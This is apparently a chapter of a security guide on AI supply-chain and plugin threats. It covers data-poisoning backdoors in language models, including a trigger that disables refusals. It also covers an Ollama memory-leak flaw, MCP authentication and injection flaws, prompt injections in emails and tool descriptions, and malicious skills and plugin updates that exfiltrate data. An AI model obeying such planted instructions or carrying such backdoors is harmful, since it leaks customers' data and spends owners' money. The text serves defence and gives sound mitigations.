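A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored version of the shop's small local model might label any message containing "with warmest kettle regards" as "refund, damaged goods", but label other messages correctly.

A backdoored model file contains the same kinds of numbers as a clean one. The model multiplies and adds them for every message, and the trigger changes the result. Safetensors stores these weights like any others, and a pickle scanner does not detect them because they contain no suspicious function. Monitoring the running model does not reveal the backdoor either, because the model can produce the wrong label without unusual file access or network connections.

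An attacker who controls the model can train a backdoor into it directly. Other attackers can try data poisoning, which means placing documents where the developer is likely to collect training data, such as on public websites. The CSA's taxonomy lists data poisoning as a separate category, although a poisoned model that a company downloads is also a supply chain threat.

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be much harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500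 poisoned documents into the training data. In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be efficient.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its answers. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so it is low for ordinary sentences and high for random text. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by 50.

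The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but it did not work with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not noticeably weaken the attack.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents needed to fill 0.1% |
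|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

An attacker could write 250 web pages in a few days, while writing 155,000 would take a large operation. The figure of 250 applies only to this trigger and this behaviour, and the experiments included no amount between 100 and 250.

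### How far the poisoning result extends

Gibberish is among the least harmful things a backdoor could produce. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during the first phase of training, before a model has learned to follow instructions. If the shop's assistant replied with random characters, the customer would complain and the shop would know something was wrong. To create a backdoor that approves a refund or leaks an address, an attacker would need to teach the model something more complicated, and this experiment doesn't show how many documents that would take.

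Commercial models also go through post-training, in which developers teach them to answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. The study did not test whether a backdoor from the first phase would survive post-training. Souly and colleagues describe the evidence from other work as mixed and state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. The poisoned documents also have to get past the developer's data filters. Pages ending in several hundred random tokens would be fairly easy to filter out, but a more careful attacker would write documents that look normal.

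The fine-tuning experiments in the same study come closer to serious harm, because the backdoor switched off a safeguard and the poisoned data was used in the last stage of training. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, which had already learned to follow instructions, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The researchers obtained a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

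The attacker does need access to the fine-tuning data, which is usually harder to reach than the public web. But if the shop fine-tunes its small model on customers' old messages and the labels they received, customers have written much of that data. Without breaking into anything, someone could send a few hundred messages that all describe broken kettles and contain the same odd phrase. The model might then learn to connect the phrase with the refund label. Removing near-duplicates and limiting how many examples can come from one account would make this attack harder.

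More training on clean data can weaken a backdoor but does not reliably remove it. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, and a company that downloads a model cannot know how that was done.

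### The Ollama flaw

Data-only formats contain no commands, but the program that opens them can still have flaws. Ollama is a popular open-source inference server that lets people run models on their own computers. Its models use GGUF, a data-only format whose header records where each block of numbers starts and how long it is. Ollama versions before 0.17.1 did not properly check these values against the actual length of the file.

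The flaw has the identifier CVE-2026-7482, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) reproduces the official description, published on 4 May 2026. An attack works like this:

1. The attacker sends the server a GGUF file and asks it to create a model. The header claims, for example, that a block is 5,000 bytes long when the file contains only 1,000.
2. The server starts quantisation, which rewrites the numbers in a less precise form to save memory. It reads the 1,000 real bytes and then continues into whatever happens to be next in its own memory.
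3. The server writes the result into the new model file, which now contains pieces of that memory.
4. The attacker tells the server to upload the model to a registry that the attacker controls, and recovers the data from it.

The memory may contain API keys, the service's standing instructions and other users' conversations. The attacker gets them through two ordinary functions, creating a model and uploading one. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that neither requires a login in the standard version of Ollama. Unlike an attack that uses a malicious pickle file, this one does not depend on the victim choosing a bad model, because the attacker uploads the file.

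The attack works only if the attacker can reach the server. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), a copy of the official record, gives a severity of 9.1 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 8.8 on the next. It notes that a default installation accepts connections only from the same computer. A documented setting opens the server to the network, and many people use it. The shop might well use it too if its gateway runs on a different machine, because the gateway could not otherwise reach the small local model.

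Cyera, the company that discovered the flaw, estimated in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that it was "potentially impacting 300,000 servers globally". The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) gives a figure of over 300,000, but this appears to be the same estimate. Attackers could probably have exploited fewer servers than that, since some would have been running a newer version or been behind a login. The official record confirms large exposure on the public internet but gives no number.

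Updating to 0.17.1 fixes the flaw, but the shop should also let only its gateway connect to the server. It can limit what a similar flaw would leak by keeping the payment company's key and the login for the hosted model off that server. The small model only sorts messages, so its server doesn't need either one.

### What a model signature can establish

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model after training and checking the signature before deployment and while the model is in use. This check would reveal that someone had altered the weights in storage, or that the new owner of an abandoned account had replaced them, but not that the model already had a backdoor when the developer signed it. The signature on a backdoored model would still correctly identify its publisher, as it did with LiteLLM's malicious October release.

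Tools for signing models exist, such as the open-source project Sigstore, but users also have to check the signatures. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories that used flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from. This finding probably exaggerates the problem, because developers who check carefully are less likely to use a flagged model, and a search for common patterns can miss a rare check. Still, it suggests that publishing more signatures would change little unless the loading software verified them by default.

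### What a bill of materials leaves out

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in software or an AI system. For a model, the Coalition for Secure AI wants records to cover the versions and origins of the training data, file hashes, the processing steps and any earlier model the developer started from. Such a list is most useful after someone discovers a problem. On the day of the Ollama advisory, the shop could have searched its list for every machine with a version before 0.17.1.

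Hugging Face tags that name a model's base model can help trace the descendants of a bad model. Nguyen and colleagues used these tags to identify 419 models that others had fine-tuned from flagged ones. Uploaders provide the tags themselves, however, and if one leaves the tag out, by accident or on purpose, that model and its descendants can't be traced back to the original this way.

Training data is the weakest part of the list. An entry such as "public web pages, collected in March" may be true without showing that 250 of those pages were poisoned. Hashes can prove that the developer used exactly the recorded files, but they will also match if those files were poisoned from the start.

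An audit would be hard even with full access to the training data. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens. If a typical document has 1,680 tokens, like the poisoned ones in the study, that is about 155 million documents. An auditor who reads 10,000 of them at random has a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. To have a 50% chance, the auditor would have to read about 430,000. Software could search for repeated phrases much faster, but it would also find many harmless ones. If the maker of a hosted model keeps the data secret, the shop can't use either method.

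### The limits of behavioural testing

Unlike signatures and lists, behavioural tests examine what a model does. The shop can run its small model on 1,000 old messages and estimate fairly accurately how often it chooses the wrong label. The same tests reveal almost nothing about a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues found that phrases similar to the trigger usually did not set off their backdoors, so a tester who tries a similar phrase may see no sign of the backdoor.

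Guessing can realistically find only the simplest triggers. A three-word phrase drawn from a list of 10,000 common words has a trillion possible combinations, and at a million tests a day, trying them all would take about 2,700 years. Researchers are working on more efficient search methods, but a search that finds nothing would not prove that the model has no hidden trigger.

The shop can do more by limiting what a backdoor could achieve. Its small model should produce one of perhaps a dozen labels, so the application can reject anything else, including gibberish. A false "refund, damaged goods" label would still pass, which is another reason for the refund plugin to check the warehouse records before it pays.

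## Plugins with weak identity checks, excessive permissions or unsafe inputs

Some plugins are hostile from the start, but a plugin whose developers meant well can also do a lot of damage. The kettle shop's developers wrote the refund plugin themselves, and nobody has tampered with it, but it can still pay refunds to people who aren't owed them because it acts on text from a model.

Many plugins now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. The application that talks to the model is the host, and the plugin is a server that offers one or more tools. A component of the host, called the client, exchanges messages with the server. At the shop, the web application is the host, and the refund plugin could be an MCP server with one tool, called "refund".

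### One plugin call, step by step

1. The host asks the plugin what it can do. The plugin returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the format of its arguments, and the host adds all this to the model's context. The host trusts the plugin to describe itself accurately. If the description leaves out that refunds are final, the model may request one too readily.
2. The model picks the tool and writes the arguments, here an order number and a sum of 39 euros. It relies on whatever text is in its context, so a lying customer or a line in the warranty can change the call.
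3. The host checks the format of the arguments and may ask a person to approve the call. The format check rejects "thirty-nine" where a number belongs, but it accepts an order number that belongs to somebody else.
4. The plugin runs the call with a credential for the payment company. The payment company trusts the credential. It sees a valid request from the shop and can't tell which customer asked for the refund.
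5. The plugin returns the result as text, and the host adds it to the model's context. The model uses it to decide what to do next, so false or hostile text in the result can lead to another call.

MCP fixes the format of these messages, but it does not enforce limits on privileges or make sure that a tool's behavior matches its description (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *VIPER-MCP*).

How well the approval in step 3 works depends on who gives it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow in which the client obtains the user's permission before it invokes any tool. That works for a programmer whose agent tries to delete her files. But the user of the shop's assistant is the customer, and her permission doesn't protect the shop because she will approve her own refund.

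### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP

Researchers found such problems before MCP existed. OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. That year, *LLM Platform Security*, by Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, described how plugins, users and the platform could attack one another, and identified plugins in OpenAI's store that showed the potential for such attacks.

In March 2024 Salt Labs, Salt Security's research team, described several login flaws affecting ChatGPT plugins. One was in ChatGPT's installation process and let an attacker add a plugin to a victim's account using the attacker's own credentials. Another was in a framework for building plugins. The framework did not properly check who was logging in, so an attacker could take over someone else's connection to a service such as GitHub. OpenAI closed its plugin system a month later.

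Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Unlike ChatGPT plugins, which worked with one company's product, MCP plugins can work with any host that supports the standard. Hasan and colleagues list Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare among the early adopters. A developer can now write one plugin that runs in applications she has never seen, for users she has no standard way to identify.

### Missing authentication

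Authentication means checking who is making a request. A plugin that runs on the user's own computer often needs no login because outsiders can't reach it over the network, but the same plugin on a public server does need one.

The first version of MCP did not require authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to MCP's origins as a tool for local use. The March 2025 version introduced OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to her account at another service without sharing her password. The program instead receives an access token, which the service can limit or revoke.

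Zhou and colleagues searched the internet for MCP servers and confirmed 7,973 live ones by starting an MCP session with each. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone who connected. Another 29% used a fixed token or key, and about 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them, but one let anyone who connected query a company's internal customer database, which held more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

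*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a higher figure, with 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacking OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a key, so these servers were not necessarily open. In the only scan for which Padilla reports the number of open servers, 106 of 464 (23%) let anyone use their tools.

Adding a login does not guarantee that a server is secure either. Zhou and colleagues tested the OAuth process on 119 servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. These were the servers that let new clients register automatically and that the researchers could test from beginning to end, so the result may not hold for the other 2,300 or so that use OAuth.

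### The confused deputy

A deputy acts with authority that someone else has given it. Security engineers call it a confused deputy when a person without that authority gets the deputy to use it for them.

A refund plugin that pays out on another customer's order number is a confused deputy, because it uses the shop's authority for a customer who has no right to the refund. The plugin may check the credential of the shop's web application every time, but this shows only that the request came from it.

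To prevent this, the web application can send the plugin the logged-in customer's identity, and the plugin can check that this customer owns the order. The application has to take the identity from the login, because a prompt injection can change it if the model supplies it as an argument.

The problem also occurs during OAuth logins. Suppose a calendar plugin serves many users but presents itself to the calendar company as a single application:

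1. A user approves the plugin once, and the calendar company remembers her approval.
2. An attacker registers a program of his own with the plugin and sends the user a link that starts a login for that program.
3. The calendar company recognises the plugin and skips the approval page.
4. The login code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for access to the user's calendar.

Many plugins could make this mistake. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 (68%) connected to another service on the user's behalf.

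### Permissions wider than the task

Like PocketOS, the shop can end up with a token that allows far more than the task requires.

Suppose the shop's payment account contains 60,000 euros and its largest recent order was 2,400 euros. The payment company never refunds more than the customer originally paid. The refund plugin holds a company-wide token that permits every action in the account, including transfers to any bank. If the plugin passes on whatever action the model requests, one call from a deceived model can empty the account, but if the plugin's code allows only refunds, that call can lose at most 2,400 euros.

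The shop could instead give the plugin a token that is valid for one customer, one action (a refund) and a total of 39 euros:

| Token | What the plugin's code allows | Greatest loss from one deceived call |
|---|---|---|
| Company-wide | Any action | 60,000 euros |
| Company-wide | Refunds only | 2,400 euros |
| One customer, refunds only, 39 euros in total | Either of the above | 39 euros |

Restricting the code reduces the largest possible loss by a factor of 25, and restricting the token reduces it by a factor of about 1,500. The narrow token also protects the shop if someone steals the token, whereas a thief with the company-wide token can bypass the plugin's code by calling the payment company directly.

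The limit has to apply to the total refunded, because a customer with ten past orders could otherwise collect ten refunds of up to 39 euros each. The web application has to take the sum from the order record before the model's request arrives. If the model could choose the sum, an attacker would have it request a 2,400-euro token. If the payment company does not offer tokens this narrow, the shop can build a small refund service that keeps the company-wide token and enforces the limits itself. That service needs careful protection, but it is much smaller than the whole assistant and contains no model.

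A narrow token does not stop a customer from lying about a cracked kettle. If a trick worked on all 30 of the shop's daily refunds, the shop would still lose 1,170 euros a day, so it also needs the warehouse check and a daily limit.

### The token theft at Salesloft Drift

Tokens can also leak from the plugin's supplier. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Many of these businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held the access tokens for these connections.

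Hackers stole the tokens and used them to copy data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025. Google said that the incident involved no vulnerability in Salesforce (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). The requests carried valid tokens, so Salesforce treated them as coming from Drift. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the hackers also sought other credentials, such as keys for Amazon's cloud.

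The attack affected more than Salesforce. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* reports that on 9 August the thieves used stolen tokens to enter a small number of Google mailboxes connected to Drift. On 20 August Salesloft asked customers to renew their Salesforce connections without telling them that the tokens had been stolen. Customers learned of the theft from Google six days later.

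None of this required deceiving a model, and a customer who inspected every call Drift made before August would have found nothing wrong. But customers could influence how much access Drift's tokens gave. If a chat agent only needs to add the names of interested visitors, it can use a token that adds records but can't read them, which is of little use to a data thief.

According to Paganini, the thieves also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Anyone with a valid refresh token can keep renewing access until someone revokes the token, so short-lived access tokens would have given only limited protection.

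### Arguments that reach a shell, a database or a file path

Suppose the shop adds a plugin that stores customers' photos of damaged goods. The model supplies a file name, and the plugin inserts it into a command for the server's shell, the program that runs typed commands. A semicolon separates shell commands, so if the file name contains a semicolon followed by a second command, the server runs that command too, with all the plugin's permissions. The host's format check doesn't catch this, because the file name is valid text.

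Sun and colleagues found a flaw like this in bytebot, a popular program that lets an agent operate a desktop computer. Its file-writing tool put the file path into a command that ran with administrator rights, so an attacker could use a crafted path to take full control of the container, the isolated environment in which bytebot runs.

The same mistake occurs with other kinds of arguments. A plugin that pastes an order number into a database command has an SQL injection flaw, like the one in LiteLLM. Adversa AI lists another, which Akamai found in the MCP server for the Apache Doris database. In a file path, two dots mean "one folder up", so a path with enough of them can lead out of the photo folder to the server's passwords. A plugin that fetches any web address can fetch an internal one that outsiders can't reach, such as the address where a cloud server gets its own credentials.

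Programmers have known the remedies for decades. The plugin can pass the file name to the program separately from the command, so that a semicolon is treated as just another character in the name. Databases let the plugin separate queries from data in the same way. The plugin can also work out where a path actually leads and reject anything outside the permitted folder.

The model sometimes stops an attack by refusing or rewriting an obviously malicious argument. Sun and colleagues' testing program got around this by rephrasing its prompts until one worked. It scanned 39,884 code repositories of MCP servers, found 106 previously unknown flaws, and confirmed each with a prompt that made an agent trigger it. By the time of publication, 67 had received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities. The researchers did not count tools designed to run any command the model sends, which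 don't have this kind of flaw but are at least as dangerous if an attacker can use them.

### The flaw in mcp-remote

Software that only connects a host to a plugin can have the same weakness. Some hosts could originally connect only to plugins on the same computer, and mcp-remote is a small program that links them to plugins elsewhere. In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2025-6514, rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

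When mcp-remote connects to a server that requires a login, it requests the address of the login page and opens it. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 did not check this address properly, so a malicious server could send one that ran a command on the user's computer. JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) demonstrated this with an address that started the Windows calculator. According to SecurityBrief UK, the flaw was harder to exploit on macOS and Linux. Version 0.1.16 fixed it.

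The attack happened during the login, so neither a careful model nor an approval step for tool calls would have prevented it. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw in mcp-remote exposes AI systems to compromise* reports more than 437,000 downloads. An attacker also needed the user to connect to a malicious server, so this figure is not a count of victims. GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) reproduces the official record, which lists no known exploitation, but the US agency CISA made that entry 24 minutes after publication, which left little time for any to occur.

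### How common the flaws are

Estimates of how many MCP servers have flaws range from about 1% to 97%. The best-known figure comes from Hasan and colleagues, who collected 1,899 open-source servers in March 2025. They excluded projects with fewer than ten stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and scanned the remaining 583 with SonarQube, a general tool that searches source code for known mistakes. It found vulnerabilities in 42 servers (7.2%). The most common, found in 3.6% of servers, was a password or key left in the code.

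The researchers also looked for tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model. The scanner for this took a lot of work to set up, so they used a random sample of 83 servers and completed 73 scans. They report potential poisoning in four servers (5.5%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 13%. Hasan and colleagues kept both percentages in their April 2026 revision.

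Other studies, most of them larger, have produced very different results:

| Study | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 repositories, with a general code scanner | 7.2% with a vulnerability |
| *MCP-in-SoS* | 222 repositories, with three code analysers | 86% with a weakness |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 registry entries | 833 vulnerable servers |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories, with working attacks | 106 confirmed new flaws |
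| Chen and colleagues | 64,611 servers, with existing MCP scanners | 96.89% "risky" according to the scanners |

*MCP-in-SoS* (2026) counted weaknesses whether or not an attacker could exploit them, which explains some of the gap between 7.2% and 86%. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) summarises the result of Li and Gao, who focused on misleading names and the information in registries. Their 833 servers are about 1.2% of the entries.

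*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for judging the others because it tested the scanners as well as the servers. In a manual check of a sample of the scanners' alerts, fewer than half were correct. The scanners also disagreed with one another.

If half of all alerts are false, the share of servers with a real problem depends on how many alerts each flagged server has. With one alert each, the share would fall from 97% to about 48%. With ten independent alerts each, the chance that all ten were false would be one in 1,024, so almost every flagged server would have at least one real problem, though perhaps a trivial one.

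Tests on live servers avoid some of these difficulties. Padilla's program reported command injection on 38 of the 414 servers he tested (about 9%). But it reported 275 findings, not counting those about authentication, and he wrote up only 68 vulnerabilities for disclosure, so the 38 may well include false alarms. He works alone, and outsiders can't check most of the 68 yet because 49 were still confidential when he published.

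None of these percentages measures the share of plugins in use that an attacker could exploit. The 106 flaws Sun and colleagues reported are the strongest evidence because each came with a working attack, but 106 is a minimum count. The shop learns more by testing its own two plugins than from these averages.

### Prompt injections in returned text

A plugin with none of these flaws can still return text that a stranger wrote. Suppose the restaurant that bought the coffee machines emails the shop and includes a line telling the assistant that the machines have been returned and to refund the 2,400 euros immediately. The mail plugin accurately returns the email, which enters the model's context together with the shop's own instructions, and the model may follow the restaurant's instruction.

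The mail plugin can't remove all such lines, because customers legitimately write about refunds. The host can mark the email as outside text, which may make the model less likely to obey it but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Padilla traces several kinds of MCP vulnerability to the connection between ordinary language and the code that runs afterwards.

The harm an injection can do depends on which other plugins are connected. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers and identified some that bring in outside text, such as a search tool, and others that reach private data, such as a file reader. When both are used in the same conversation, instructions on a web page found by the search tool can make the model open a private file and send its contents out through a messaging tool. Reviewing the three tools separately might miss this risk, because each may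 be harmless alone.

Only the host has information about the full combination of plugins. The shop's application could block the refund tool as soon as an email enters the context and keep it blocked until an employee approves the payment. The assistant could then no longer handle emailed refund requests on its own.

### Who is at fault when an injection succeeds

If the restaurant gets its 2,400 euros, the plugin's developer can argue that the plugin received a correct request from an authorised host. The host's developer can reply that the model made the request. The model's maker can point out that nobody has found a reliable way to make a model ignore instructions in its input, and that the shop knew this when it connected the plugin to its bank account.

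Researchers assign responsibility to different parts of the system. Sun and colleagues treat unchecked arguments as flaws in the plugins and report them to the plugins' developers, though they note that developers tend to rely on the agent to supply safe arguments. Padilla treats injections in documents as a threat to the host's side and left them out of his server tests. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) also examines the host and describes human approval as one defence against unwanted tool calls. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) proposes adding security guidance to the tool descriptions that the model reads. This is easy to implement because the developer only has to change text, but it relies on the judgement of the same model that the injection is meant to deceive.

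It makes more sense to assign each check to the component that has the information for it. The refund plugin can look up whether the machines came back, so it should do that before paying instead of relying on the model's output. The application has a record of who has logged in and which text came from outside, so it should pass on the user's identity and decide when a person must approve an action. The model cannot independently verify either fact. Its developer can make injections less likely to succeed, but a shop that relies on this alone has no protection when one does.

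The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, divides the duties similarly, although its detailed authorisation rules mainly concern tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to name the plugin it wants a token for and to store tokens securely. The plugin must reject any token not issued for it and must not forward the client's token to another service, so the refund plugin needs a separate token for the payment company. A plugin that connects many clients to another service under one fixed identity must get the user's consent for each newly registered client, which prevents the calendar attack. The document sets no requirements for the model.

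Login remains optional in MCP, as Padilla notes, so these rules do nothing for servers without it. For servers that use OAuth, the July edition discourages the old method by which any program could register itself with a login server, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*. Zhou and colleagues had found flaws in that method on 96.6% of the servers they tested.

Developers have complained that the rules for connecting plugins to other services are incomplete. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) objected that the June 2025 MCP specification forbade plugins to forward tokens but offered no standard way to log in to the next service, so even official plugins could not comply. In May 2026, *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, 2026) reported that a request for a standard way to act on a user's behalf was still open and that companies were improvising.

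The rules on token audience limit where a token works, but not how much money can be moved with it. The shop's refund plugin could check every incoming token, obtain a separate one from the payment company and meet all of these requirements, yet still have access to the full 60,000 euros through that separate token.

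## Malicious plugins and the marketplaces that distribute them

The kettle shop's mail plugin comes from an outside developer through a marketplace, and the shop can't know what that developer intends. A hostile developer has three main ways to do harm. He can put harmful code in the plugin, hide instructions in the text that the model reads, or publish a harmless plugin and change it later in an update. Harmful code works much as it did in LiteLLM and runs with the plugin's permissions. Hidden instructions can work even if nobody ever uses the plugin.

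### Instructions in a plugin's description

The model receives the descriptions of all connected plugins, including those it never calls. Suppose a shop adds a free postage calculator whose description includes an instruction to copy every confirmation email to an archive address. A customer then asks for a refund. The model has no reason to call the calculator, but the instruction is in its context, so it may add the address when it calls the mail plugin. If it does, the mail plugin, which the shop trusts, sends out the customer's details, and the calculator's log shows no activity.

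Tool poisoning, which Hasan and colleagues looked for in MCP servers, requires a model that follows an instruction in one plugin's description and a second plugin that can carry it out. Reading the description before installation gives limited protection, because a plugin hosted on its developer's server can return a different description the next time the host connects.

### Skills

A skill is a plugin that consists mostly of written instructions. It is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains a short description and longer instructions for a task. The folder sometimes also contains scripts for the agent to run. Anthropic's Claude Code introduced skills in October 2025, and coding agents from OpenAI and Google support them too. The agent first loads the short description of every installed skill, then the full text of a skill that fits the task. A hostile description can therefore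 affect the agent before anyone uses the skill, as with the postage calculator.

Code scanners look for suspicious commands, such as one that uploads a file. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) points out that an ordinary English sentence asking the agent to send the file has the same effect and contains no command to find. The attacker can phrase the request in endless ways. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 88.5% of the skills it analysed contained only instructions and no code.

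*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 82 malicious skills that combined a harmless cover story with a hidden purpose. Of these, 34 were meant to install malware during setup. Others switched off safety controls or recorded every message the user wrote. One skill sent the agent's financial queries through a server the attacker controlled, so the attacker could see which shares a user asked about and any login tokens sent with the query.

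### The postmark-mcp update

Postmark, a service that sends emails for other companies' software, publishes an official MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 a developer copied that code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. The copy worked, but version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. An automated system at Koi Security, which sells protection against such software, flagged the change in behaviour.

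If the shop had used this plugin, customers would have received their confirmations as usual, and the plugin would have reported success to the model. An employee approving each email would have seen only the recipient the model had specified, because the plugin added the other recipient afterwards.

Koi Security describes the danger as a tool that people trust for months before it becomes malicious. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, which means this package was harmless for only about two days. Users probably trusted it more because of Postmark's name than because of its own record.

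Estimates of the damage are rough. Koi Security reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and assumed 10 to 50 emails a day for each of the resulting 300 organisations, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Paubox puts the total at 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. Applying the same 20% gives about 330 users, close to Koi Security's figure, but nobody has measured the share in active use or the number of emails. Some downloads were of earlier, harmless versions.

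The developer deleted the package after Koi Security contacted him. This stopped new installations, but existing copies kept forwarding mail until their owners removed them. Waiting a week before installing updates might not have helped, because OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, appeared nine days after the hostile version. Both LiteLLM attacks, by contrast, ended within hours.

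Two months earlier, in July 2025, an outsider tampered with an official product, Amazon's coding assistant for Visual Studio Code. Version 1.84.0 of the assistant, Amazon Q Developer, contained hidden instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Checking that the extension came from Amazon would not have protected users, because the tampered version was an official release. Amazon traced the intrusion to a GitHub token in its build system that had overly broad permissions. It said that a syntax error had kept the instructions from running, and it replaced the version.

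### ClawHub in early 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, where it can execute commands, manage files and use their accounts. Its users get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026 anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, and nobody reviewed the skills first.

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi Security, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with help from his own OpenClaw agent. Koi Security reports that they found 341 malicious skills (12%) and that Yomtov checked every finding himself. Of these, 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign, which the company named ClawHavoc.

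The attackers disguised the campaign's skills as things people search for, such as cryptocurrency wallets, video summaries and tools for Google's office software. Each skill's page looked professional but listed a "prerequisite" that the user had to install. On Windows, this was a program that recorded keystrokes. On a Mac, the user had to paste in a terminal command that installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, chat logs and the keys that developers use to log in to servers.

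Of six skills that worked differently, two had a back door hidden inside a working search function, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it. Another was disguised as a weather tool and sent out the file where OpenClaw kept its keys.

The counts vary widely between sources:

| Source | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, first audit | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
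| Koi Security, 16 February | 824 | over 10,700 | under 8% |
| Bitdefender, early February | not given | not given | about 17% |
| OWASP, for ClawHavoc alone | 1,184 | not given | not given |

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites Bitdefender's figure, which covers the skills Bitdefender analysed from the marketplace's first weeks. The 1,184 skills OWASP reports came from 12 publisher accounts.

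None of these figures shows how many people lost data. They are also a poor guide to the number of attackers, because uploading another copy takes almost no effort. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that one account published more than 300 infected skills. According to OWASP, five of the seven most downloaded skills were malware at the worst point. That is more alarming than any of the percentages, although publishers can inflate download counts.

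ClawHub first added a way for users to report suspicious skills. In February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, would check every upload. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes the process:

1. ClawHub calculates the skill's hash and looks for a match in VirusTotal's records.
2. If there is none, VirusTotal analyses the skill, partly with a language model that assesses what it does.
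3. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a harmless verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones.
4. It scans all active skills again every day.

OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the scan was "not a silver bullet" and could miss a well-hidden prompt injection. An attacker can get past step 1 by changing one character, so catching new malware depends on the analysis in step 2.

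### Vulnerable and malicious skills

*Agent Skills in the Wild* covers vulnerabilities in general, including those caused by malice. In December 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two websites that list skills found on GitHub. They removed duplicates, very short texts, skills that weren't in English and skills whose source had disappeared, then analysed the remaining 31,132.

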